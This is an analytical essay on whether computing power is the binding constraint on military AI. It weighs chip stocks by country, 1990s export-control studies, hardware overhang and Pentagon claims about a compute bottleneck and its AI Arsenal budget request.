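# Is computing power the binding constraint on AI-enabled conflict?

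## Compute, its military forms, and what a binding constraint is

Compute, or computing power, is the capacity of machines to carry out arithmetic. Artificial intelligence (AI) uses large amounts of it, and governments now treat the chips that supply it as a strategic good, subsidising production at home and restricting sales to rivals. Armed forces use AI to search imagery, sort intercepted messages and steer drones. Analysts disagree about whether the supply of compute sets the limit on what AI can do in war and in rivalry between states short of war. Some say it does, because AI is the main way to turn large amounts of compute into military effect. Others think existing chips and models are enough. Still others expect data, trained people, munitions, communications or institutions to become the limit before chips do.

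Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things under the same word, so the units need settling before the arguments.

### Operations, chips and tokens

Compute can be measured by the work done or by the number of machines. Engineers measure the size of a computing job by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The machines are AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which developed from computer graphics chips.

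*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development and deployment. The part of development that takes the most compute is training, in which the system works through a large body of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model. A model is built once through training, but inference happens each time somebody uses it, whether on a photograph or on a page of intercepted text. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long, so a 750-word intelligence summary is roughly 1,000 tokens. Every token that a model reads or writes adds to the compute needed for inference.

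The compute needed for training and inference depends on the kind of model. A task-specific model is small and does a single job, such as recognising vehicles in video. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models, and a force that downloads one needs compute for inference but not for the original training. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI by controlling its chips, but they name specialised military AI as a small-scale use of compute that could pose major risks and that such control would probably miss.

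### Where military AI runs

The largest computers are in data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, defines an "AI data centre" as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run specialised AI hardware. The largest it knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and draws 1,246 megawatts. A military can use such a data centre to train models, search years of archived imagery or run a frontier model for planning, as long as its links to the site keep working.

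Servers near the front sit in a command post, a ship or a vehicle, and serve the units around them over local radio or cable when the long-distance link is down. They need their own electricity supply. The Colossus 2 data centre draws about 0.84 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power, and Epoch AI adds 20 to 50 per cent for cooling and other overheads at the sites it covers. At those rates, a field server with the computing power of ten H100s would need about 10 to 13 kilowatts. That requires a generator and fuel, and creates a heat source that an enemy can look for.

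Edge compute is processing done by chips on the drone, vehicle or sensor itself, without a link to a data centre. It lets a drone keep following its target after jamming has cut off the operator, but battery and weight tightly limit the size of the model it can run.

Compute in one of these places is a poor substitute for compute in another, since a rack in Tennessee cannot guide a drone that has lost its radio link. But engineers can train a recognition model in a data centre and copy it onto ten thousand drones with almost no further computation, so a force may depend on large machines during development and hardly at all during combat. It therefore helps to speak of usable compute, meaning the compute that a force can reach and power, and is cleared to use, at the time of need.

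### The world stock and who holds it

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The results are based on company revenues, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They also include delivered chips that nobody has yet plugged in.

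By this count, Epoch AI put total sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. The stock had tripled within twelve months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A rough calculation from these rounded figures implies a stock of about 30 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Growth has slowed from its peak, with the capacity added each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once.

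Peak operations are a crude measure of the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent keeps a long record of its work in memory, so the size and speed of a chip's memory and its links to other chips matter as well as its arithmetic speed. Using an index that accounts for these factors, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times over the year in which peak operations grew 2.6 times. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the calculation in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The calculation assumes a model that already holds 262,000 tokens in memory and takes in about 1,000 new ones with each request. Under that load, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200. When Epoch AI checked these calculated figures with an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the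 predicted throughput. Even with that discount, two countries with equal stocks in H100-equivalents could differ widely in how many agents they can run if one of them holds mostly older chips.

The most widely cited national shares of compute are 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. They appear, for instance, in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The figures come from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, which measured the performance of known GPU clusters by the country where they were located. Newer estimates use customs records and domestic production data to trace where chips went. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Because the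 two counts measure different things, the lower figure for China is not evidence that its share fell.

Still, there are signs that the gap is widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* breaks down Epoch AI's figures by year and puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent between 2022 and 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also estimates that China has 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but under 10 per cent of their computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Banyan Hill publishes an investment newsletter, which is not an ideal source for these figures, but its totals agree with those Epoch AI published.

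Estimates of China's computing power depend on whether they count the chips located there, the chips Chinese companies own or the chips Chinese customers use. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Use is harder to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Counts of the chips inside China leave out the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese customers rent, a practice Epoch AI notes is generally lawful. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

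ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the computing power available to China, including rented capacity, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million that October, including about a million from foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Growth could explain most of the difference, since 2.8 million in April would have become about 4.5 million by October if China's supply had grown at the world's pace.

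These figures are all for countries, and an army cannot assume that it can use its country's chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They bought it to serve paying customers, so a defence ministry has to rent, contract for or commandeer that capacity, and then clear it for secret data.

### What it means for an input to bind

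Any activity that needs several inputs can stall for lack of one while the others go unused. The binding constraint is the only input whose increase would raise output now.

For example, suppose an intelligence cell looks for vehicles in aerial images. Its sensors deliver 1,500 images a day, its chips can scan 1,000, and its analysts can check 400 of the scanned ones. A commander can act on an image only after an analyst has checked it, so the cell's output is 400 images a day. The analysts are the binding constraint, because adding one who can check 40 images a day would raise output to 440, while doubling the chips or adding another drone would leave it at 400.

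The cell now gets AI agents that can check images in an analyst's place, using five scans in total for each image. The analysts' 400 images take 400 of the day's 1,000 scans. The agents use the other 600, which previously went to waste, to check 120 more images, so output rises to 520. If the cell then doubles its chips, it has 2,000 scans a day. That leaves 1,600 for the agents, enough to check 320 images, and output reaches 720. Compute is now the binding constraint because the agents can substitute for analysts, who were the binding constraint before.

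More analysts would still help. Doubling their number instead of the chips would raise output to 840 images a day, because an analyst uses one scan per image and an agent uses five. Once machines can stand in for people, both inputs raise output, so compute is the binding constraint in the strict sense only while the number of analysts is fixed. In a war that may be most of the time, because analysts take long to train. The size of the gain from more compute also depends on how many scans an agent needs. If it needed 100 per image, the agents would add six images a day and doubling the chips would add another ten, so compute would still bind but more of it would make little difference. At 5,900 scans a day the cell checks all 1,500 images, and beyond that only more sensors help.

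The binding constraint shifts among real inputs in the same way, but more slowly. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a state's AI capacity as a system in which accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers each take a different time to expand. A state rich in accelerators can grow its capacity for a while, then stall because it lacks the electricity or water to run them. An adversary can cause the stall by attacking whichever input is short. The model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it cannot be used to identify which input is short today. Because it measures a state's national power in AI by its total computing speed, it is useful for studying what limits compute but not for deciding whether compute limits military power.

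### Four questions in one

Whether compute is the constraint depends on which compute is meant. A force can be short of usable compute even when chips are plentiful worldwide, because a cable has been cut, fuel has run out or a security clearance is missing. Buying accelerators will not fix these problems, and the millions of chips in commercial data centres do not show that the force has the compute it needs.

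Whether compute is the binding constraint also depends on whose military is in question, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others. The United States has most of the world's AI compute on its own soil. China has far less, and some of that is smuggled in or rented from foreign owners. A small state or an armed group may own almost no compute and still run an open-weight model on a few chips.

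Whether compute is the binding constraint depends just as much on the task. "Military AI" includes both spotting tanks in a video feed with a task-specific model and keeping thousands of agents working on intercepted messages. The same army could have compute to spare for spotting tanks while not having enough for the messages.

The claim that existing compute is enough can mean two things. The weaker version is that nobody needs to make more chips, though the existing ones may still need better software. This is the idea of a hardware overhang, a stock of existing chips that new software could put to a new use at once. The stronger version is that a military needs neither new chips nor new models, only the will and organisation to use what it can already get. People sometimes move from either version to the claim that today's models are good enough. That claim is separate and can be true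 even when chips are short, because a model that is good enough for one headquarters still needs enough chips to run in all of them.

The image cell shows how much the two readings differ. Its 600 wasted scans were a small overhang, and new software turned them into 120 more checked images without any new chips. The weaker reading therefore holds for the cell up to 520 images, but the stronger one was false from the start because the agents were new. The weaker reading also fails beyond 520 images, because the cell had to buy hardware to reach 720.

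## What militaries could do with computing power without AI

Armed forces paid for many of the first electronic computers, so compute had military uses before AI. AI may still be the main way to turn compute into military effect, in the narrower sense that the older uses need little compute by today's standards and would gain little from more machines. Whether that is right depends on how much compute each use needed and why adding more stopped helping.

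### The older uses and where each levels off

Artillery crews aim with firing tables, which list the elevation a gun needs for each range, wind and type of shell. In the Second World War, a person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out one trajectory, and a table required about 3,000 trajectories. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer finished in 1945, largely to speed this up. ENIAC computed a trajectory in about 30 seconds, which cut the arithmetic for a table from 60,000 hours to 25. More computing power could add little after that, because gusts, worn barrels and uneven propellant scatter shells no matter how exact the calculation is.

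Codebreaking can use any amount of computing power, but extra power makes a difference only for a narrow range of key lengths. The simplest attack tries every possible key, and each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the work. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in under three days. A machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A cipher therefore tends to be either easy to break by this method or practically impossible, and in the second case codebreakers look for design flaws, stolen keys and careless users instead. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study of export controls for the US government, found that networks of ordinary workstations could already do significant codebreaking, since each machine can search its own share of the keys.

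Goodman and colleagues rated computers in Mtops, millions of theoretical operations per second, which measures speed, whereas FLOP counts total operations. They wrote that the common belief that designing a nuclear weapon takes enormous computing power "is not and never was true." The designers of the first American bombs used mechanical calculators. Later generations of weapons needed at least 1,500 Mtops, as well as data from test explosions, without which no computer of 1995 was likely to be enough. *Designing the Third World Bomb*, by the Wisconsin Project, a non-proliferation research group, describes the supercomputer as the most powerful tool known for designing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, which can be true even if designers don't need one.

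Maintaining an existing nuclear arsenal is the hardest case for the premise. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and has since relied on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work. In 1999 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory simulated the first stage of a thermonuclear explosion in three dimensions. The simulation occupied one of the world's largest computers for 20 days and explained why a test had failed more than 20 years earlier. *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, credits nuclear weapons work with pushing supercomputers forward more than any other use. The Chinese military has also requested chips for nuclear simulation. There is no obvious limit to how much computing power this work could use, since physicists can always add finer detail. But it mostly gives the few states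 with nuclear weapons more confidence in the ones they already have.

Aircraft designers simulate the air flowing over a wing and the radar waves bouncing off it. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe of 189 Mtops, and its senior computer scientists told Goodman and colleagues that 0.8 Mtops would have been just enough. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, wrote in his memoir that the aircraft had flat facets because the computers of the time could not handle curves. Goodman and colleagues call that a myth and attribute the facets to the radar frequencies the aircraft had to evade. Even if Rich was right, weak computers changed the aircraft's shape but did not stop Lockheed from building it, and Goodman and colleagues thought advanced composite materials were a much greater obstacle for other countries. Submarine design needed more computing power.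 One American project modelled how sound travels through a hull and the surrounding water, which took at least 2,000 runs of 10 to 20 hours each on a Cray supercomputer of 21,125 Mtops. That is two to four and a half years of machine time, so a faster computer would have helped a great deal.

Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how each cell affects its neighbours. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of cells on the map and requires a time step half as long, so the amount of computation grows about eightfold. In 1995 a workstation of 200 Mtops could run a global model with cells 120 kilometres across, while a tactical forecast at 45 kilometres needed more than 10,000 Mtops. Finer grids help a commander who is planning an air assault or expecting a gas attack. But small errors in the observations grow until the forecast is no longer useful, at around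 two weeks ahead, and a larger computer extends that limit very little.

The benefit of more computing power for radar and sonar processing levels off because the sensors deliver only so much data. Goodman and colleagues estimate that making a radar image takes about 500 to 1,500 operations per pixel. At that rate, one planned drone's processor, sustaining 50 billion operations a second, would have taken two to seven seconds to process each strip of 1,500 by 150,000 pixels. Once a processor keeps pace with the radar, a faster one is idle part of the time unless engineers improve the radar or find a more elaborate way to analyse the signal.

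### The minimum-performance studies of the 1990s

Goodman and colleagues collected these figures to find out whether Washington could still justify restricting computer exports. They reasoned that a restriction makes sense only if some important military task needs a fast computer, a hostile country is able to pursue that task, and governments can in practice keep such computers from that country. They therefore looked for two speeds. The lower bound was the speed of machines so small, common and easy to upgrade that nobody could track them. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000. The upper bound was the lowest speed above that level that an important task required.

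To find the upper bound, researchers reviewed about 700 applications in the US Defense Department. They asked engineers for the least computing power each application needed, which was often far less than the engineers were using.

| Task | Computer in use, Mtops | Least that would do, Mtops |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | mechanical calculators | no computer |
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
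| A competing design for the stealth bomber | 189 | 189 |
| A candidate design for a joint strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Shipboard infrared tracking of anti-ship missiles | about 13,000 (planned) | about 7,400 |
| Acoustic model of a shallow seabed | 21,125 | 8,000–9,600 |
| Tactical weather forecast, 45 km grid | 10,625 | more than 10,000 |
| Sonar array with several towed lines | none yet | at least 120,000 |

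More than two-thirds of the weapons-development tasks with available data could run on computers below the lower bound. Of the remaining tasks, about 5 per cent needed 7,000 to 8,000 Mtops, and a smaller but still significant number needed 10,000 or more. Requirements were higher in the field, where virtually all the military operations examined needed at least 7,000 Mtops and most needed over 10,000, because a ship or aircraft has to process sensor data as it arrives. A cluster of cheap workstations would not fit on board or run on a few kilowatts. Computing power was therefore a constraint in the 1990s, chiefly where the computer had to be small, light and close to the sensor.

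The proportions are rough because the team had about three months, could interview only a small fraction of the projects, and relied on engineers' partly subjective guesses about the least powerful computer that would work. The figures also reflect American methods. Scientists with weaker computers might have found cleverer methods, which would lower the minimums further.

In January 1996 the government loosened its controls, allowing civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China to import computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), shows how much officials disagreed about the reasons. The Commerce Department said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that computing power was secondary for many military purposes. When the auditors asked for evidence,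 it cited only the 1995 Stanford study. The Defense Department regarded fast computers as an enabling technology for modern warfare. According to GAO, nuclear weapons were the only area in which the government had worked out how particular countries might use such computers. The Energy Department expected China to benefit most in that area, especially under a test ban. The auditors' complaint is fair, but it concerns what other countries would do with fast computers and doesn't affect the American minimums.

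In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise and judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past." They found that there were many military applications, but that it had become hard to find one that was very important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that would be much easier with a computer whose export could still be controlled.

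Today's chips far exceed these minimums. One H100 performs about 34 trillion operations a second in the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations use, according to Nvidia's specifications, or very roughly 34 million Mtops. That is more than 280 times the minimum for the towed sonar, the most demanding task in the table. Real speed also depends on memory and on how well a task divides among processors, but the gap is wide enough to allow for that.

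This comparison concerns minimums, but users usually want more. Goodman and colleagues observed that scientists soon outgrow every new computer because it lets them pose more detailed problems. They also expected new applications that nobody had yet thought of. Demand for compute therefore kept growing, but its military value leveled off in most of the older uses because a more detailed answer seldom changed what a force could do.

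### Watching, judging and planning

The older uses also depended on people, who had to look at the improved tables, designs, forecasts and images and decide what to do. The 1991 Gulf War shows how little raw speed helped with the rest of the work. Most of the American communications network ran on workstations of about 20 to 50 Mtops, and in late 1990 it could not cope. It was running efficiently by the time of the ground attack in February, and Goodman and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to better software on the same hardware. They also thought that doctrine mattered at least as much as the computers in systems for managing a battle.

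Better sensors then made the shortage of people worse. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the flow of information outgrew what military staff could handle, so the US military started Project Maven in 2017. The project used AI to pick out objects in imagery and video that analysts had no time to watch. A faster computer could already have sharpened every frame, but without software that recognised objects such as trucks, people still had to look for them.

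Some weapons could fire on their own long before Maven. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, can both fire without further human action once their crews switch them to that mode. As the Hoover essay points out, neither contains AI in the modern sense. They work because the problem is narrow. A radar measures an object's speed and course, and fixed rules determine whether to fire, for example at an object diving at a ship at twice the speed of sound. Engineers have never written adequate rules for telling a fuel truck from a school bus in a blurred photograph.

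Phalanx and Patriot therefore show that automated killing doesn't need AI, but they barely weaken the premise, because they also need very little compute. The Navy installed its first Phalanx guns around 1980, with the processors of that time. More compute would not have prevented Patriot's best-known failure. In February 1991, a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. The error made the battery look for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong part of the sky, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

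### Simulation machines and AI chips

Rounding errors are also why computers built for simulation differ from those built for AI. A simulation repeats a calculation millions of times, each step starting from the result of the last, so small errors can build up. Physicists usually store each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, because a model's output rarely depends on the exact value of any one parameter. Developers run them in 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a chip of the same size and power can do many more of these smaller operations.

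An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, nearly 60 times its standard 64-bit rate. Each processor in Nvidia's newer GB300 has more than twice the H100's 8-bit speed but performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, less than a twentieth of the H100's rate. Counting chips in H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit arithmetic, therefore greatly overstates how useful a stock of new chips would be to a weapons laboratory. Programmers can assemble some high-precision calculations from many low-precision ones, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

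This gives the premise limited support. As manufacturers design chips more narrowly for AI, a military that owns them has fewer other ways to use them at full capacity. But even the GB300's reduced 64-bit rate is about ten times what the towed sonar needed, and the mismatch matters mainly for the largest simulations, such as those of nuclear warheads.

AI can also reduce the demand for computing. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, while a conventional forecast takes a supercomputer much longer. But GraphCast was trained on decades of past weather reconstructed partly with conventional models, so those models are still needed.

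### The hardware overhang

The narrower premise holds, with nuclear simulation as the main exception. Without AI, militaries had uses for compute, but not for tens of millions of accelerators. This does not settle whether compute is the binding constraint. If AI makes large amounts of compute militarily useful, a force with capable software can use extra chips, and a shortage of chips will hold it back. But companies have already bought millions of these chips for civilian purposes, and the chips could run military software as soon as someone writes it.

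That second possibility is called a hardware overhang. The idea comes from writing on human-level AI. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg described the mechanism in a 2010 paper, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it under this name in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose human-level AI lacks only the right software. While researchers work on it, chips keep getting cheaper and more numerous. When the software works, its owners can run it on many machines at once, so capability jumps instead of rising at the pace of chip production.

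Something like this has happened once on a small scale. Manufacturers developed GPUs to draw computer graphics, and researchers then found that these chips, which were already on sale, could also train neural networks. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the current era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to that discovery.

Language models create another overhang, because building one takes far more compute than using it for a single task. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. The compute that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore run it on 45 trillion. If training took 100 days, the same machines could then process about 450 billion tokens a day, equivalent to 450 million intelligence summaries of 1,000 tokens each. Real output would be lower, since chips work less efficiently when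 they generate text one token at a time, but the developer would still have a large capacity as soon as training ended.

Most of these chips are already busy with paying customers' work, so diverting them to military use would be expensive. But a government at war can buy or requisition the computing power it needs much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

A deeper objection is that software and hardware develop together. Researchers develop methods on the machines they have, and they favour methods that improve with more computing. After researchers discovered that GPUs could train neural networks, developers scaled up. Sastry and colleagues describe large-scale work as often requiring thousands of specialised chips in a single cluster. A new frontier model is therefore likely to need the largest machines available from the start, leaving less spare computing power than Bostrom's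 scenario assumes. The objection is much weaker for small models. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems can perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models. A recognition program that fits on one chip could spread across a large existing stock of chips almost at once.

Even with an overhang, it would matter who holds the chips. If the United States and China obtained the same new program for sorting intercepted messages on the same day, and each ran it on all its chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies, based on Epoch AI's count of the compute supplied to each since 2022.

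## The case that compute is the limit

Seven times as many copies of a program are worth having only if the extra copies do something useful. People who think compute is the limit believe that they do. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. AI is the main way to turn large amounts of compute into military effect.
2. AI performs better with more compute, both when developers use more to train a model and when users let it work longer or run more copies.
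3. A chip that is busy with one task cannot do another at the same time, so every new use of AI competes with the existing ones.
4. A few companies control the supply of chips, and a state that is short of them cannot quickly get more.
5. Whoever has more compute can therefore field more and better AI, and gains a military advantage from it.

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if a force with more AI also has enough sensors, analysts, missiles and radio links to use it, which none of the premises states. The imaginary image cell began with idle chips and too few analysts, so more compute would not have helped it.

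### Support for the premises

The older military uses of compute support the first premise, with nuclear simulation as the main exception. To link compute to performance, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Its 2025 essay notes that scores have risen with training compute for over a decade, while the compute used grew by several orders of magnitude. But these benchmarks test reasoning and school mathematics, and a model that gains ten points on them may be no better at finding a missile launcher under camouflage netting. Besides training models, developers need chips to run experiments, generate artificial training data and serve their users.

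Compute differs from the other ingredients of AI because a chip busy with one job is unavailable for others. Once engineers have labelled a million photographs of vehicles, every unit can use them at once, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Suppose a command has 1,000 chips, each running one agent, with 600 agents sorting intercepted messages and 400 testing war plans. If a cyberattack then takes 500 agents to contain, they have to come from those two jobs. Some work can wait until night, and engineers can pause a training run and resume it later, but this helps less in a crisis, when every headquarters is likely to want its agents at the same time.

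IAPS estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia and Google design. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. A country outside this supply chain would have to reproduce several of the hardest manufacturing processes in the world. Yet the world's stock of AI chips has been more than doubling every year, so total supply is not growing slowly. The premise is more convincing as a claim about relative position, namely that a state the suppliers refuse to serve cannot catch up in the time most wars last.

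### From one input among three to the main one

An early and influential source for this way of thinking is *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University. Buchanan described modern AI as the product of algorithms, data and computing power, and used these three inputs to identify which policies could affect it. He later advised the Biden White House, which restricted exports of advanced chips to China. All three inputs are necessary in the triad, so it gives no reason to expect compute to run out first.

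IAPS goes further and argues that compute matters more than talent or data. It calls compute a strategic resource, as oil and steelmaking capacity were in the twentieth century, because it is scarce, useful to both armies and economies, and concentrated enough for governments to control. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. That shows how much the company values additional compute, but it is weaker evidence about armies, which don't sell the output of their models.

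### How far compute resembles oil

Compute most resembles oil in that one country can restrict another's supply. The United States cut off oil exports to Japan in 1941, and fuel shortages hampered both Japan and Germany during the war. IAPS points out that advanced AI chips have even fewer producers than oil had then, and that Washington already restricts sales of both the chips and the machines that make them.

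The evidence for scarcity is weaker. IAPS notes that demand exceeds supply and that Nvidia's flagship chip cost three times as much in 2025 as its counterpart five years earlier, after inflation. But the newer chip does far more computing, so the price of a given amount of computing can fall even when the price of a chip triples. IAPS also observes that hardware has steadily become more cost-effective.

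An oil embargo can ground an air force once its reserves are gone. Chips can run for years, so a chip embargo leaves the target with every chip it already has and mainly slows the growth of its computing power. In this respect compute is closer to steelmaking capacity, the other half of the IAPS comparison. A country can store oil before a war, but it can't store computing time, because any hour a chip sits idle is lost. It can stockpile chips, though they fall behind newer ones every year.

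Unlike fuel, compute can also be rented and used remotely. A laboratory in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia. Rented compute already supplies a sizeable part of China's needs, and it weakens Washington's control in peacetime, when most training takes place. It is much less useful in war, because the owner can close the account, the enemy can cut the cable, and few armed forces would put secret data on a machine in another country. It may therefore be adequate for building a military model but too unreliable for running one in combat.

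The largest difference is that the same chips do more each year as software improves. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS attributes this to better algorithms and better Nvidia chips. It quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who concluded that scarcity encourages innovation and that American controls had pushed Chinese companies towards efficient methods.

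IAPS replies that efficiency has raised the demand for compute. When algorithms improve, developers train larger models and sell existing ones more cheaply to more people, and no company working towards advanced AI has ever had enough compute. William Stanley Jevons observed the same pattern in 1865, when Britain was burning more coal as steam engines became more efficient. IAPS adds that countries and companies are buying as many chips as they can. If having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imported chips and companies would sell theirs.

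This counters the claim that scarcity is a benefit, but not the weaker claim that a country can manage despite it. Efficiency raises total demand for compute only if the added use outweighs the savings. If software halves the compute needed to scan an image, an army's total use rises only if it scans more than twice as many images. AI companies have found new customers fast enough for their total use to rise. But an army with a fixed number of drones may run out of images to scan and so need less compute, although it could use the spare compute to run agents that study each image for longer.

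Better software can also make both sides more capable without changing their relative advantage. Suppose one country has seven times as much compute as another, and both obtain software that is twice as efficient. Both countries' outputs double, so the ratio stays at seven to one. But if the weaker country had only half the compute it needed to plan an air campaign, it now has enough. The case for compute as the limit is therefore strongest in direct contests between AI systems, such as attack and defence in cyberspace, where a side gains by outdoing its opponent. It is weakest for tasks with a fixed standard of success, such as recognising a tank.

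### The Pentagon's bottleneck

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May 2026 that "compute is a bottleneck." According to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, he worried more about whether computing capacity could keep up with what American troops wanted to do than about the adversary. He compared the military's AI to a Ferrari and compute to its fuel.

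Stanley was drawing on that year's war with Iran. He said US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, network use had quadrupled, and AI agents were processing 894 million tokens a day. These figures show that use grew quickly, but not that it reached a limit, because use can quadruple on machines that were mostly idle. To show a bottleneck, he would have needed examples of jobs that waited or failed for lack of chips, and an account of what commanders would have done with the results. The remarks DefenseScoop reported include neither.

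His remarks better support the narrower claim that the shortage he described is at least partly a shortage of usable compute, and that some of the remedy is administrative. He wanted more capacity at every level of classification, and he described an effort to remove bureaucratic obstacles such as the approvals software needs before it can run on military networks. The Pentagon had also just signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks.

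David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, made a broader case in a *Washington Post* article. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that a shortfall in storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic." Deptula reasons that the side that senses, decides and acts fastest will win, and that this takes vast quantities of data and the computing capacity to train AI on it. His argument covers storage and data as much as chips, and he assumes that processing is what slows a force down.

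Stanley had a reason to stress the shortage, because his department was asking Congress for a large amount of computing money when he spoke. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had the same reason when he told senators that month that the United States had to "stay ahead on chips, power, innovation and capital formation," according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Deptula had no budget request of his own, but he was defending data centres against growing public opposition. They may still be right, and officials who run the systems are well placed to notice a shortage, but their statements need figures to support them.

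### The AI Arsenal request

The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for a programme called the AI Arsenal in fiscal 2027, about 2 per cent of its proposed $1.45 trillion budget. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, it would build hardened data centres at several sites, all accredited for highly classified work, and fill them with a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers. The government would own them instead of paying for scattered clusters as it does now.

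If a data centre costs $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, and each H100-equivalent draws about a kilowatt with cooling, the request would pay for roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2 per cent of the world's stock in mid-2026. Hardening the buildings would reduce the number of chips. The Pentagon would control this compute and could use it for secret data, so it would be more useful in a war than the same number of chips in a commercial cloud.

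Congress had not agreed to pay for the AI infrastructure by early December 2026. The administration put $350 billion of its defence budget, including the money for AI infrastructure, into a separate bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives the AI request as $46 billion. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the same figure and calls it a multi-year investment, which may explain why it is higher than the $29.5 billion for 2027.

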